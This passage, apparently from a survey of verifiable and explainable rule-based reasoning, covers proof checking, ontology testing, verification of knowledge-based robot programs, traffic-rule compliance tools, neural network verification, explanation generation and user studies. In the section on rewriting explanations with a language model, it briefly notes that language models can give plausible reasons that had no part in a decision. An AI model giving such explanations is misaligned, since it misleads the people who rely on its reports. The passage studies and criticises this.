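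The prototype also treated any statement without premises as a stored fact, so it would have accepted "cup 1 is empty" even if the engine had invented it. A hospital would need to close this gap, and Tantow and colleagues recommend listing the stored facts explicitly in real use. The checker could then detect an invented fact, but not a false fact that the camera software had stored.

Checking proofs also doesn't reveal omissions. CozoDB correctly returned node 1, which has a valid proof, but it omitted node 0, so there was no proof of that node to check. A robot's reasoner could similarly fail to derive a scald hazard. The Lean program includes a separate test for omissions, which takes all the facts an engine has produced and looks for a rule whose conditions they meet but whose conclusion is missing. The researchers describe this test as a first version that lacks the optimizations needed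 for large amounts of data.

### The set of rules

A checker accepts any conclusion that follows from the rules, including a dangerous one. Suppose an engineer enters the threshold for a hot liquid as 90 °C instead of 60 °C, so the ontology treats a liquid as hot only above 90 °C and as cool otherwise. The thermometer correctly measures the tea at 78 °C. The reasoner derives that the tea is cool and the cup is not a scald hazard, so the robot hands the cup to the patient.

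The usual automatic tests don't find this mistake. A consistency test checks whether the ontology has any model, and a test for unsatisfiable classes checks whether each class could have a member. An ontology can pass the first and fail the second, as Rovai's merged vocabularies showed, but this one passes both. A cup of water at 95 °C can belong to "scald hazard", and a glass of iced tea can belong to "safe drink". These tests find rules that contradict one another, but the rule with 90 in it is consistent with the others. They take one run of the reasoner for the whole ontology and at most one for each class.

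Competency questions can find the mistake. These are questions that an ontology must be able to answer, which its developers collect before or during its construction, together with the right answers. One for the hospital might be "Is a cup of tea at 78 °C a scald hazard?" The expected answer is yes, and the faulty ontology answers no. A question about temperature t reveals the error only if

60 < t ≤ 90

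so a developer who asked about boiling water and chilled juice would get the right answer both times. Questions just above and below the threshold, at 61 °C and 59 °C, are more useful. Some questions should also test for conclusions that must not follow, since an ontology that classified every drink as a hazard would answer the question about 78 °C correctly.

Developers can also test the questions by changing a rule and checking whether any answer changes, a method called mutation testing. If someone changes 60 to 90 in a rule and every question still gets the expected answer, the list needs another question.

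A stronger test covers all temperatures at once. The engineer defines a class of "drinks above 60 °C that the robot may hand over" and requires that it be unsatisfiable. The reasoner proves that nothing could belong to the class if the threshold is correct, and otherwise finds a possible member, such as tea at 78 °C. Engineers usually check for unsatisfiable classes to find errors, but here the class is meant to be unsatisfiable.

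The rule and the test both use 60 °C, which could be wrong. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission warns that water at 130 °F, about 54 °C, can cause third-degree burns in thirty seconds. A patient who can't move a spilled drink off the skin may be exposed for that long. If the engineer copied both numbers from the same document, the test shows only that the copies match. The expected answers should therefore come from someone who knows about burns and hasn't seen the rules.

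### Everything the program could do

Correct rules don't guarantee a safe robot, because a control program determines when to consult them and how to use the answer. Suppose one program hands over a cup unless it is known to be a scald hazard, and another hands it over only if the drink is known to be cool. They behave identically while the thermometer works, but when it fails, the first program hands over cups whose temperature is unknown.

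Model checking can find such a difference before anyone uses the robot. A model checker explores every state that a program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. For the hospital, the property could be

□(HandedOver(cup 1) → K Cool(cup 1))

where □ means "at every moment" and K means "the robot knows that". The second program satisfies the property. For the first, the model checker returns a run that violates it, in which the thermometer gives no reading and the robot hands over the cup anyway.

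Researchers call programs that test what the robot knows knowledge-based programs. Combining such programs with description logic is an old idea. *Description Logic Knowledge and Action Bases* (2014) traces it to a proposal from 1999 for describing the routines of a mobile robot. Zarrieß and Claßen, in *Verification of Knowledge-Based Programs over Description Logic Actions*, worked out when a computer can verify these programs. Their example is a factory robot that repairs a gear system before switching it on:

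1. As long as the robot hasn't ruled out every fault it knows of, it picks one that it is unsure about, tests for it and repairs it if necessary.
2. It switches the gear on and senses whether the gear is running.
3. If it doesn't know that the gear is running, it raises an alarm.

The property to verify is that if the gear starts out with a critical fault that the robot doesn't know of, the robot will eventually learn that such a fault exists. The robot can infer this without observing the fault. According to its description of the action, switching the gear on works unless the gear has a critical fault. By the time the robot tries this, it has ruled out every fault it knows of, so if the gear doesn't start, the cause must be one it doesn't know of.

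To verify a property for every run of the control program, a verifier has to track the true situation, every situation the robot considers possible, and the part of the program still to run. When the robot senses something, it discards the situations that are inconsistent with the result. When it acts, the true situation and all the remaining possible ones change.

Verifying knowledge-based programs is undecidable in general. Zarrieß and Claßen prove this by showing that such a program can simulate a two-counter machine, a simple device that can carry out any computation. A general verifier could therefore determine whether an arbitrary computation ever stops, which is impossible. Verification remains undecidable even without background axioms or sensing, and with only the simplest kinds of action. The main cause is that the robot can pick any object from an infinite supply.

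Verification becomes decidable if the robot may pick only objects that it knows have a particular property or stand in a particular relation. The property must not be one that everything has. For example, the rule allows "Pick something that you know is a fault", because only finitely many named things qualify, but not "Pick something that you know is not a fault of this gear", which could apply to infinitely many things. With this restriction, a verifier can group the infinitely many situations into finitely many types that behave alike, then use ordinary model checking on the types. Relaxing the restriction in any of several natural ways makes verification undecidable again.

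Under this restriction, the robot can infer that an unknown fault exists but can't choose that fault and repair it. A hospital robot would likewise need names in advance for all the cups it might choose, or general names such as "the cup in the gripper", even though new cups arrive on every trolley.

Other restrictions also work:

- A 2013 method by Claßen and colleagues, described in *On the Verification of Belief Programs* (2022), uses a logic limited to two variables, doesn't let the program freely pick the objects it acts on, and requires each action to affect only the objects it names. Repairing one gear meets the last condition, but cutting the power to every machine in the building doesn't.
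- *LTLf Synthesis on First-Order Agent Programs in Nondeterministic Environments* (2024) also mentions theories that limit how many objects any situation describes. As with the other methods, verification relies on reducing infinitely many states to finitely many.

Verification is harder when robots reason with probabilities. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) reports that verifying programs that act on degrees of belief can be undecidable even when actions have the same effects in every situation, although a decidable fragment exists. This affects robots that calculate how likely a drink is to be hot instead of storing "hot" as a fact.

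A decidable check can still be slow. The method by Zarrieß and Claßen may need memory that grows doubly exponentially with the size of the input, and they leave open whether a better method exists. Their paper gives a proof but no running times. While running such a program, the robot has to work out the result of a given sequence of actions, which is easier but can still take exponential time.

A successful verification also depends on the description of the actions. In this framework, sensing is always correct, and the robot knows every effect of its actions. If a power cut at the factory keeps a working gear from starting, the robot concludes that the gear has an unknown critical fault. The verification didn't cover this case because nobody had included electricity in the description. The software on the robot can also differ from the program that the engineers verified, for example because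 someone rewrote it in another language.

### The record of an accident

After an accident, investigators can rerun the reasoner on the facts and rules the robot used. They need the version of the rules then in force, the timestamped facts, a record of any readings whose absence a default relied on, and the action the robot carried out. They also need the same version of the reasoner, or a checked proof.

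Suppose the thermometer's probe slipped out of the cup and a patient was scalded. The record includes "thermometer 1 read 22 °C at 10:14", and the replay gives the same result as before, that the robot may hand over the cup. This shows that the permission followed from the recorded facts and rules. The investigators can then change one fact at a time. If they replace 22 °C with 78 °C, the handover is forbidden, so the permission depended on the reading. They need other evidence, such as a camera image or a nurse's account, to find out that the probe was hanging in the air. If the replay gives a different result from the original, the record is incomplete, the software has changed, or the reasoner has a bug.

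Storing only facts and rules takes little space, but then no one can check whether the robot perceived its surroundings correctly. Raw sensor data allows that check but takes up far more space. Even Zaki's small wheeled robot produced about 2.4 gigabytes an hour. A hospital could keep the facts permanently and the raw data for a few days, or only for the minutes around an alarm.

### Traffic law and the RDFox project

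Carmakers have a commercial reason to keep such records, because their responsibility for a car's driving grows as the car takes over from the driver. In May 2026, the software company Ignite by Forvia Hella and Oxford Semantic Technologies, a Samsung subsidiary, announced a tool that checks automated driving against machine-readable traffic rules. The companies describe it as giving the car a rulebook and a memory. Tarre (2026), in *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance*, reports that the tool uses Oxford Semantic Technologies' reasoner, RDFox, and compares a car's behaviour with the rules in simulation and in operation.

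The idea grew out of Ignite's Traffic Rules Engine, which its parent company presented as a concept in 2024. According to FORVIA HELLA, the engine uses sensor and map data to assess manoeuvres before the car makes them and alerts the car's control system if one would break the law. It can also receive new rules remotely when a country changes its laws. In the conference material *Explainable Compliance in AD* (2026), Felix Kortmann, Ignite's chief technology officer, proposes giving engineers and regulators proof trees and logs as evidence.

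The companies make strong claims for the result. In Computer Weekly's *Ignite, OST drive to solve autonomous vehicle challenges with AI*, Kortmann promises "deterministic evidence" of safe and lawful behaviour for European approval. Peter Crocker, chief executive of Oxford Semantic Technologies, claims in the same article that "we can see exactly why a vehicle acts in a certain way". Ian Horrocks, an Oxford professor, praises the approach for making decisions traceable. He is an authority on reasoners and helped develop HermiT, but he co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, so his praise is not independent.

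A deterministic reasoner always gives the same result from the same facts and rules, but that result can be wrong if the facts are. If a sensor error makes the car record a wet road as dry, the reasoner will reach the same wrong verdict every time. The UK Highway Code recommends a gap of at least two seconds to the vehicle ahead on fast roads, and at least double that when the road is wet. At 30 metres per second, these gaps are at least 60 metres and 120 metres. If a car is 70 metres behind a lorry in the rain but has recorded the road as dry, the reasoner will produce a logically valid proof that the car is keeping the recommended distance.

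Crocker's claim also goes further than the design allows. *A Complement to Machine Learning* (Larkin, 2026) describes learned models proposing what the car should do and RDFox checking whether the proposal satisfies the rules. If the car changes lanes, the proof shows why the rules allowed it, but the learned model may have proposed the change for a reason that no rule mentions. The record fully explains a decision only when a rule caused the car to reject a manoeuvre.

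Translating the law is also difficult. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025) calls encoding a whole traffic code arduous and notes that researchers often start with a subset, such as the rules for motorways. Where the law uses a word like "safe", someone has to supply a number and be able to defend it legally. Kortmann (2026) acknowledges the problems of interpretation, conflicting requirements and differences between countries. In the summary of a November talk, *Unlocking automated driving level 3 & 4 through explainable compliance*, Kortmann promises to handle ambiguity systematically and resolve conflicts deterministically. A fixed method for choosing between two readings of a law makes the choice predictable, but a court could still prefer the other reading.

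As of early December 2026, neither company appears to have published test results. In July 2025, Forvia Hella aimed to install the Traffic Rules Engine in a vehicle by the end of that year and have the testing organization TÜV Rheinland validate it on a track, starting with motorway driving, but no findings from such a test seem to be public. Larkin (2026), in *Explainable Knowledge-Based AI Could Unlock the Next Era of Autonomous Driving*, reports that the partners have demonstrated the new architecture, and MarkLines' *Ignite by FORVIA HELLA and 51Sim partner to advance regulatory simulation validation* covers an agreement to combine Ignite's engine with another company's simulator. Neither the demonstration nor the agreement shows how often the engine misses a violation or reports one that didn't happen.

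A useful test would have traffic lawyers judge a large set of recorded situations and compare their verdicts with the engine's. The engine would run once on the true facts and once on the facts from the car's sensors, to separate errors in the rules from errors in perception. Separating errors this way for the Legislated Planner showed that perception caused most of the violations.

Academic work on traffic rules also depends on perception. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine Tuning Vision Language Action Models* (2026) encodes parts of the Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority, checks a driving model against them, and uses the results as feedback for training. Software converts the model's output into true-or-false statements about the scene, and a reasoner called PyReason applies the rules to those statements. If the model overlooks a pedestrian, the rules on giving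 way to pedestrians have nothing to apply to. The feedback can then reward the model for obeying the law in a scene it has misdescribed, unless something else corrects the description.

### Proving properties of a neural network

Other researchers verify neural networks directly. They treat a network as a mathematical function and prove that its output stays within certain limits for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tested. Suppose a very small network sets the speed v of the hospital robot's arm, in metres per second, from the distance d to the nearest person, in metres. The arm must not exceed 0.15 metres per second when someone is within 0.3 metres. The network computes

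a = max(0, d), b = max(0, d − 0.1), v = a − b

A quick method works out the range of each value separately. For d between 0 and 0.3, a lies between 0 and 0.3, and b between 0 and 0.2, so v is at most 0.3. This bound is correct but too weak to prove the requirement, because the method treats a and b as independent when both depend on d. An exact method considers two cases. If d is at most 0.1, then b is 0 and v equals d, which is at most 0.1. If d is greater than 0.1, then v = d − (d − 0.1) = 0.1. The speed therefore never exceeds 0.1, so the requirement holds for every distance in the range.

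Each ReLU unit in a neural network can double the number of cases to check, and verifying such networks is NP-complete in general. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues introduced a verifier called Reluplex and applied it to 45 networks designed to help unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, each with 300 of these units. They proved that one network always advises a strong right turn when another aircraft is close and approaching from the left. For another network, they found an input that violated a desired property. Newer verifiers, such as α,β-CROWN, compute tighter ranges for the units' values and split into cases only where necessary. They can prove some properties of networks with millions of parameters, but the vision-language-action models that now control robot arms have billions.

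An ontology can't prove a property like the speed limit above because it doesn't contain the network's parameters. "The arm slows down near people" could only appear in it as an assumption. Network verification can also prove that small changes to an image, such as slightly altering the brightness of every pixel, never change the label from "tea" to something else. Reasoning about tea and liquids can't establish this either.

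A rule about patients and scald hazards is easy to state in an ontology but has no direct translation into pixels. This limits network verification, because the requirement has to refer to the network's inputs and outputs, and nobody can write a formula that picks out exactly the images that show a full cup of tea. Verifiers therefore start from particular images and prove that the label stays the same for slightly altered versions of them. If the network mistakes a certain full cup for an empty one, the verifier may prove that the network reliably makes the same mistake under small changes in brightness.

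Both fields also rely on tools that can be wrong. A verifier may use exact arithmetic while the robot's computer rounds its numbers, so a property that has been proved can still fail on the robot. Some network verifiers now produce proofs that a separate program can check, as Datalog engines do.

The hospital could use one method to prove that the network moving the robot's arm stays within a speed limit, and the other to check the rules that decide who gets which drink. Those rules take the camera network's output, such as the label "tea", as a premise, and neither method can prove that the label is right for the next cup.

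## Turning an inference chain into an explanation people can use

Suppose the hospital robot holds back a cup of tea and the patient asks why. If the robot read the reasoner's four-step proof aloud, the patient would learn that tea is a liquid and that the cup belongs to a class called "scald hazard". A more useful answer would be that the tea is at 78 °C and has to cool to 60 °C first. This answer is much shorter but still faithful to the proof, because both figures come from it.

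### Selecting, ordering and wording the steps

Which steps to keep depends on who is asking. The patient needs the temperature and the limit, while an engineer who suspects a fault needs to know which thermometer took the reading, and when. A program can do part of this selection if it has a list of rules that the listener already knows. It can leave out a known rule such as "tea is a liquid" and merge the steps on either side, so that the remaining steps still form a valid proof.

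The explanation may also have to follow a different order from the proof. A proof runs from facts to conclusion, but the patient already knows the conclusion from seeing the robot refuse, so the answer can begin with the reason.

The simplest way to put a step into words is to use a template. For an experiment with students, Borgwardt and colleagues used templates such as "From the facts that … and that …, it follows that …" and filled the gaps with each step's premises and conclusion. A template can't add anything that the step doesn't contain, which is one reason why researchers at the Bank of Italy also use templates to explain financial inferences. But the text gets repetitive, because the conclusion of one step appears again as a premise of the next. Many of the students found the long texts long-winded.

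A "why" question usually implies a comparison, as Tim Miller found in a 2019 review of research in philosophy and psychology. The patient may want to know why the man in the next bed got his tea. The proofs about the two cups share most of their rules, so the answer is the difference between them, which is that the man's tea was at 45 °C.

### Why this plan and not that one

Olivares-Alarcos and colleagues have automated this kind of comparison for robot plans. Their 2023 algorithm, AXON, turns the facts in a robot's knowledge base about one plan or event into a paragraph, which they call a narrative. To compare two plans using AXON, a person has to read two narratives and look for the differences. Their newer algorithm, ACXON, described in *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans*, produces a single narrative about the differences.

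In the main example, a person asks a robot to bring a drink without saying which. The robot's planner finds one plan for fetching tea from the microwave and another for fetching cola from the fridge. The tea plan has 6 tasks, a cost of 27 units and an expected duration of 27 seconds. The cola plan has 8 tasks, a cost of 59 units and an expected duration of 59 seconds. A rule classifies a plan as better if it has fewer tasks, a lower cost and a shorter expected duration, so it classifies the tea plan as better. If one plan had a lower cost but took longer, the rule would classify neither as better, though an engineer could write a different rule that gives cost more weight.

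ACXON then builds the narrative in four steps:

1. It retrieves facts about the two plans, at one of three levels of detail. Level 1 contains direct comparisons, such as "the tea plan is cheaper than the cola plan". Level 2 adds the tasks and properties of each plan. Level 3 adds facts about those, such as the amount of each cost.
2. It deletes every fact that is the same for both plans, along with any further details about that fact.
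3. It rephrases facts so that a plan is the subject where possible. "'Give object' is a task in the cola plan" becomes "the cola plan includes the task 'give object'".
4. It groups related facts into sentences, puts the direct comparisons first, and joins the parts with words such as "and", "while" and "which".

The result is accurate but awkward. It begins "'bringing tea' is better plan than and is cheaper plan than 'bringing cola'".

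The second step suits a question about which plan to choose, but it can remove important facts. If both drinks are too hot to hand over, the step drops that fact from the narrative because it is the same for both plans.

The researchers tested ACXON on 30 pairs of plans from three standard planning problems, about planetary rovers, space crew schedules, and repairs by the light of a match. They also ran AXON on each plan separately as a baseline. At level 3, ACXON used about 70% fewer facts, and the estimated time to listen to a narrative fell from 13 minutes to a little over 4. At level 2, it fell from 171 seconds to 101. At level 1, it rose from about 5 seconds to 9, because AXON states only that both are plans, while ACXON compares them. A readability formula put most of the narratives at a college reading level. Nobody outside the research team was asked to read or listen to them, so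 the test measured the narratives' length and the difficulty of their wording, but not whether they helped anyone.

Four minutes is still too long for a conversation about a drink. The researchers suggest starting with level 1 and giving more detail on request, or restricting the narrative to certain kinds of fact. When they limited the drinks example to cost and similar properties, the number of facts fell from 15 to 7.

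Even the most detailed version of the example gives the two costs, 59 and 27, but not the reason they differ. The cola plan costs more because the fridge is further away. A thirsty person would want to know this, but the narrative leaves it out because an explanation can only include reasons that are in the knowledge base.

### Rewriting the narrative with a language model

In *Ontological grounding for sound and natural robot explanations via large language models*, Olivares-Alarcos and a partly different group gave ACXON's narratives to gpt-oss:20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that runs on a single graphics card. They asked the model for a shorter narrative in simpler language with the same meaning.

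The narratives came from a laboratory version of a factory task. A robot arm and a person inspected a tray of 12 metal cases for solid-state drives, and the robot left a case to the person whenever its vision software's confidence was below a threshold. The researchers recorded 18 runs, all with the same person, and varied the threshold. For each run they stored the total time, the number of inspections, and the number of times the confidence was too low. The ontology classified a run as typical if each of these three values fell within the narrowest range that covered that value in at least 68% of the runs, and as atypical otherwise.

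Comparing every run with every other gave 153 pairs. The table shows averages before and after rewriting. Higher reading-ease scores mean easier text, and the last column shows how much the two versions' wording overlaps, with a maximum of 1.

| Level of detail | Words before | Words after | Reading ease before | Reading ease after | Word overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28 | 19 | 87 | 86 | 0.71 |
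| 2 | 742 | 105 | 68 | 81 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 1,789 | 132 | 48 | 85 | 0.79 |

At level 3, the time needed to listen to a narrative fell from about 12 minutes to under one. When the researchers asked the model in a follow-up request to shorten its explanations, those at level 3 shrank from an average of 121 words to 61. Producing an explanation took roughly 10 to 20 seconds, which is slow for a conversation.

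The researchers conclude that the rewriting preserves the meaning, but the evidence for this is weak. The only safeguards were the instruction to keep the meaning, the overlap score, and their own reading of the results. The overlap score counts words and ignores their order, so "Plan X is cheaper than plan Y" and "plan Y is cheaper than plan X" would get a perfect score of 1 although they contradict each other. The score also leaves out very common words. If "not" is among them, as it is in many lists of common words, adding or removing it doesn't change the score.

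Reading the explanations revealed one bad failure. For one pair at level 3, the model wrote a 941-word explanation that listed almost every difference and scored −147 for reading ease, far worse than the original narrative. An automatic length limit would catch this case but miss a short, fluent explanation that swapped the two plans.

A stricter check would convert each sentence of the explanation back into facts and have a program look for them in the knowledge base. "Plan Y is cheaper" would fail because the knowledge base contains the opposite. This would catch invented and reversed statements, but not omissions. In the paper's example, the first rewrite mentions that plan Y was atypical, but the shorter version requested afterwards does not. Someone has to decide which facts an explanation must include. Such checks matter because language models can also give plausible reasons that had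 no part in a decision.

The rewriting also passes on any errors in the knowledge base. In the same example, plan Y has 18 inspections, and the robot was unsure three times. With 12 cases and one extra inspection for each doubt, there should be 15. The person may have rechecked other cases, or the figure may be a mistake. The rewritten text repeats the 18 with no note about the discrepancy, as the instructions required.

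*Blending Ontologies and Language Models to Generate Sound and Natural Robot Explanations* (Olivares-Alarcos, Ahsan and colleagues, 2026), which summarizes this work, leaves experiments with users to future research.

### Asking someone to clear the way

Some questions are better answered with a request than with a comparison. If a chair blocks a robot's path, a bystander mainly needs to know what to move. *Ontology-Guided Reasoning for Affordance-Based Explanations of Robot Navigation* (Halilovic, Hasic and Krivic, 2026) proposes a method for identifying what to move, using the example of a robot librarian that has to fetch a book.

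The robot's ontology lists the nearby objects and their affordances: a chair can be moved, a door can be opened, and a person can step aside. The program first calculates C₀, the cost of the best route as things stand, which is infinite if there is no route. It then imagines one change at a time, such as opening the cabinet, and calculates the new cost C₁. The usefulness U of the change is

- U = Λ, a large fixed bonus, if there was no route before and the change creates one
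- U = C₀ − C₁, if there was already a route and the change makes it cheaper
- U = 0 otherwise

Suppose a cabinet stands in front of the robot and a cart stands in a side corridor. The robot reruns its planner on altered facts and finds that opening the cabinet creates a route, while moving the cart makes no difference, so it asks someone to open the cabinet. Because the explanation comes from these reruns, it shows what would change the outcome.

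The researchers tested the method on 1,000 computer-generated grid worlds, each with a direct corridor to the bookshelf and a longer detour. The baseline ranked objects by how close they were to the direct route and ignored whether moving them would help. The comparison covers only the 18.9% of worlds in which at least one change to an object on the direct route counted as relevant. Precision is the share of a method's top two suggestions that were relevant, and recall is the share of relevant changes among those top two.

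| | Baseline | Ontology-guided method |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Recall | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| Precision with eight extra objects | 0.57 | 0.88 |
| Recall with eight extra objects | 0.76 | 0.91 |

The extra objects were irrelevant. They made the baseline worse, as one would expect, but the new method's precision rose, and the researchers don't explain why.

The test favours the new method because a change counted as relevant if it improved the route, which is what the method calculates. The test shows that calculating the effect of a change works better than guessing it from an object's position, which is useful to know but not surprising. The worlds contained no perception errors, no real robot carried out the task, and nobody received the requests.

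The formula also fails when the robot needs two changes at once. If two chairs block the only corridor, moving either one alone leaves the robot stuck, so both changes score 0 and the robot has nothing to ask for. Testing pairs of changes would solve this, but with 20 possible changes, the planner would have to run for each of 190 pairs.

### Why the rules hold

All these methods work with facts and rules already in the knowledge base. William Clancey, a computer scientist who joined the MYCIN project in 1975, found that this leaves out much of what a learner needs. When a user asked "why?", MYCIN, a medical program, displayed its current rule. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, this feature began as a debugging command that one of MYCIN's developers had added to show the rule in the programming language LISP, and the team realized that an English version could be useful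 to doctors.

Clancey then used MYCIN's rules in GUIDON, a teaching program, and was surprised by how little the explanations helped students. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, Clancey (1993) recalls being puzzled early on by a rule that advised against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to children under seven. A trace of MYCIN's reasoning could show that the rule applied because the patient was five, but not the reason for the rule, which is that tetracycline binds to calcium in growing teeth and can stain them permanently.

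A doctor who knows the reason for the rule also knows when to break it. If a child has a life-threatening infection and no other drug will work, treating the infection matters more than avoiding stained teeth. A student or program that has only the rule can't work this out.

Clancey's *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* identifies three kinds of knowledge that MYCIN's builders used but didn't write down. Support knowledge is the reason a rule holds, such as tetracycline's effect on children's teeth. Structural knowledge is how terms relate, such as which infections are types of meningitis. Strategic knowledge is the plan behind the order of the questions. For example, one MYCIN rule checked that a patient was an adult before asking about alcoholism, so that doctors wouldn't be asked whether a toddler was an alcoholic. But the age condition looked like medical evidence in the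 rule.

The hospital robot's rules have the same weakness. A nurse who asks why the robot won't hand over tea at 62 °C will learn that the limit is 60 °C, but not who chose that limit or for whom.

The usual reply to Clancey is to store a reason and a source with each rule. For the hot drinks, the record could include the limit's purpose, which is to prevent burns from spills, along with the guideline it came from, the date, and the person who approved it. If that guideline was written for healthy adults in a staff canteen, the nurse has grounds to ask whether 60 °C is low enough for frail patients. OWL allows authors to attach such notes to axioms without changing what a reasoner derives.

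For the same reason, the robot can't use the notes to find an exception. For it to infer that a cup with a locked lid is safe, an engineer must write the reason for the ban as rules, such as "a hot drink is a hazard if it can spill" and "a drink under a locked lid cannot spill". The reasoner can then derive both the ban and the exception from these rules. But each rule needs a reason too, and at some point engineers have to stop and refer to a document or a person.

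A recorded reason may also be wrong. In the 1970s, Clancey and his colleagues saw such a record as objective documentation of why a rule is correct. By 1993, Clancey saw it as an account of the design, written after the fact, which helps later readers understand and improve a rule but doesn't prove the rule correct.

### Liking, trust, understanding and catching mistakes

The MYCIN team expected experts and others to accept a program more readily if it could explain itself (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, *Methods for Generating Explanations*). But acceptance can mean several things. A patient may like the robot's explanation, or trust the robot more because of it. An explanation can also help the patient understand the refusal well enough to predict what the robot will do with a cup at 55 °C, or help a nurse notice that the robot is wrong. These effects don't always occur together. If the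 thermometer is measuring the air, a pleasant explanation could increase the patient's trust in a robot that is about to cause a burn.

An early experiment with a real robot measured trust and understanding separately. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that opened medicine bottles, some with safety caps that have to be pushed or pinched. It learned from 64 demonstrations by people wearing a glove with force sensors. A symbolic planner learned which sequences of actions open a bottle, and a neural network predicted the next action from the forces on the gripper. The robot performed best when it combined the two.

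Participants watched the robot work while seeing some form of explanation, and rated how much they trusted it. They then watched new runs without explanations and predicted what the robot would do. Live displays of the robot's internal decisions raised trust more than a written summary did, such as one listing the key actions as pushing and twisting the cap three times each. The parts of the system that contributed most to the robot's success were not necessarily those whose displays earned the most trust.

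This doesn't show that pictures are better than words, because the live displays also contained more information and appeared while the robot was moving. A detailed running commentary might have done as well. The later papers on robot plans and blocked routes don't settle the question, since their explanations are text and have not been tested on users.

The most extensive evidence on how people read chains of reasoning comes from eight studies by researchers in Dresden and Saarbrücken. The studies concern description logic in general, not robots. *In the Head of the Beholder*, by Alrabbaa, Borgwardt and colleagues, reports the first four, which compared proofs drawn as trees with proofs written as text.

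In Study I, 16 students with some knowledge of logic worked through four medical proofs while thinking aloud. One proof showed that an ontology wrongly classified every finger amputation as a hand amputation. The students rated short proofs as easier than long ones, whether presented as trees or as text. They ranked short trees highest and long texts lowest. Their level of experience with logic had no detectable effect on which format they found easier.

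Readers who spot an odd statement in a medical example may ignore the proof, so Study III used invented words, as in "Every woal is munted only with luxis that are kakes", and tested 173 people online. Participants again ranked trees above text, but they answered questions about the proofs equally well in both formats. Clicking through a proof step by step made no difference to their scores either. The questions were very hard, with an average score of 2.4 out of 12, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

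Scores varied more between people than between formats. In Study II, which had 101 participants, a short general test of reasoning ability accounted for 30% of the variation in scores on logic tasks. In Study III, people in the upper half on that test averaged 2.9 on the proof questions, against 1.9 for the lower half. The preference for trees came mainly from the upper half, and the lower half had no clear favourite. Study IV used simpler proofs, and each of its 108 participants saw only one format. Neither format showed an advantage, and the reasoning test didn't predict the scores.

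Borgwardt and colleagues describe the other four studies in their 2026 paper. Study V tested two ways of explaining why a conclusion doesn't follow, which were to give a counterexample or to list statements that would make it follow if added. One group of the 63 computer science students saw counterexamples, another saw the missing statements, and a third saw no explanation. All three groups averaged about 21 out of 24. The tasks were so easy that explanations had little room to help, and the researchers had wanted 158 participants.

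In Study VI, 18 regular users of Protégé, a program for editing ontologies, gave interviews while repairing ontologies that lacked an expected conclusion. Sixteen preferred suggested additions over no help, and 15 said the same of counterexamples. When asked to choose between the two, ten favoured the suggestions and six the counterexamples.

Study VII tested whether people who know a subject can manage with a shorter proof. Each of the 95 participants read two proofs about invented worlds, one on magical artefacts and one on science fiction, after watching a video that taught the background to one of them. Each step stayed hidden until the participant clicked on it. The video had no measurable effect on the number of clicks, the time taken or how hard participants found the task.

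Interviews in Study VIII with seven people who knew some logic suggested why. Some opened every step because they doubted what the video had told them. Participants could also pass the comprehension test by following the wording of the questions, without looking at the proof, so neither the clicks nor the test measured quite what the researchers intended. The researchers now recommend supervised sessions, pilot studies to set the difficulty, and participants who know the logic involved.

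The table sets out what each study measured. Study II is missing because it didn't compare explanations.

| Study | Liking or perceived ease | Trust | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edmonds and colleagues | not a main measure | ratings | predictions of the robot's actions |
| Alrabbaa and colleagues, Study I | rankings and difficulty ratings | no | an expert's rating of each recorded session |
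| Alrabbaa and colleagues, Studies III and IV | difficulty ratings, and rankings in III | no | questions about the proofs |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, Study V | ratings of helpfulness | no | judging which statements follow |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, Study VI | interviews | no | no score |
| Borgwardt and colleagues, Studies VII and VIII | difficulty ratings | no | filling gaps in a text about the proof |

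The table has no column for catching mistakes because none of these studies measured it. Study VI came closest, but its participants knew from the start that something was missing, whereas a nurse beside a robot doesn't know whether anything is wrong.

A direct test would show nurses a series of decisions by the robot, some of them based on a false premise, such as a temperature taken in the air. Some nurses would see only the decision, and others would also see the list of premises, the full proof or a short narrative. The researchers would count how many dangerous handovers and how many safe ones each group stopped. They would need the second count because an explanation that made nurses suspicious of everything would lead them to stop every dangerous handover. Alrabbaa and colleagues point out that we don't yet know even whether a full proof helps people more than a bare list of premises.

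Until someone runs such a test, designers should be careful about choosing explanations by which ones people prefer. People like short explanations, but shortening one can remove the clue that reveals a mistake. "Your tea is at 22 °C, so you can have it" is brief and accurately reflects the robot's reasoning. A nurse is more likely to object if the robot adds that someone filled the cup from a boiling kettle a minute earlier. The proof that the handover is allowed doesn't use that fact, so a program that selects only from the proof would never mention it.

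## Rule-based reasoning in banks, from card authorization to supervision

Lenders put rule-based programs into daily use in the 1980s, and the Bank of Italy now runs a Datalog-based reasoner in production, so finance shows what written rules can achieve once an organization depends on them. Developers of the early programs faced some of the same problems as roboticists, such as unreliable input and users who need a decision explained quickly, although those programs were not ontology reasoners in today's sense.

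### Card charges, telexes and car dealers

American Express charge cards had no preset spending limit, so when a charge looked unusual, someone had to judge it while the customer waited in the shop. The company's main authorization system handled routine charges and referred doubtful ones to a program called the Authorizer's Assistant, which settled some automatically and passed the rest, with its advice, to a human authorizer (Dzierzanowski, Hestenes and Lawson, 1992, *The Credit Assistant*). By one company account, American Express fully deployed the program for US Personal and Gold cards in 1988, but Dzierzanowski and colleagues date its nationwide use to November 1989. The program lacked common sense and couldn't, for instance, infer anything from the shop's name or make allowances for a family emergency.

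The Credit Assistant, which reached all US centres in December 1991, advised analysts about accounts that statistical models had marked as risky. Its rules worked forwards from the account data. The analyst saw the notable features of the account and a recommendation, from another review in a few weeks to cancelling the card. The rules also covered state law, since a debt collection method that is legal in Minnesota might be illegal in Maine.

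One component of the Credit Assistant determined why the statistical models had picked an account. Unless it had access to the models' calculations, the reason it gave was a reconstruction, like rules that someone writes afterward to explain what a neural network did. Managers could adjust the program from a control panel, and on a busy day they could let it settle certain cases without involving a person. A full record of a decision would therefore have to include the panel's setting as well as the rules and facts.

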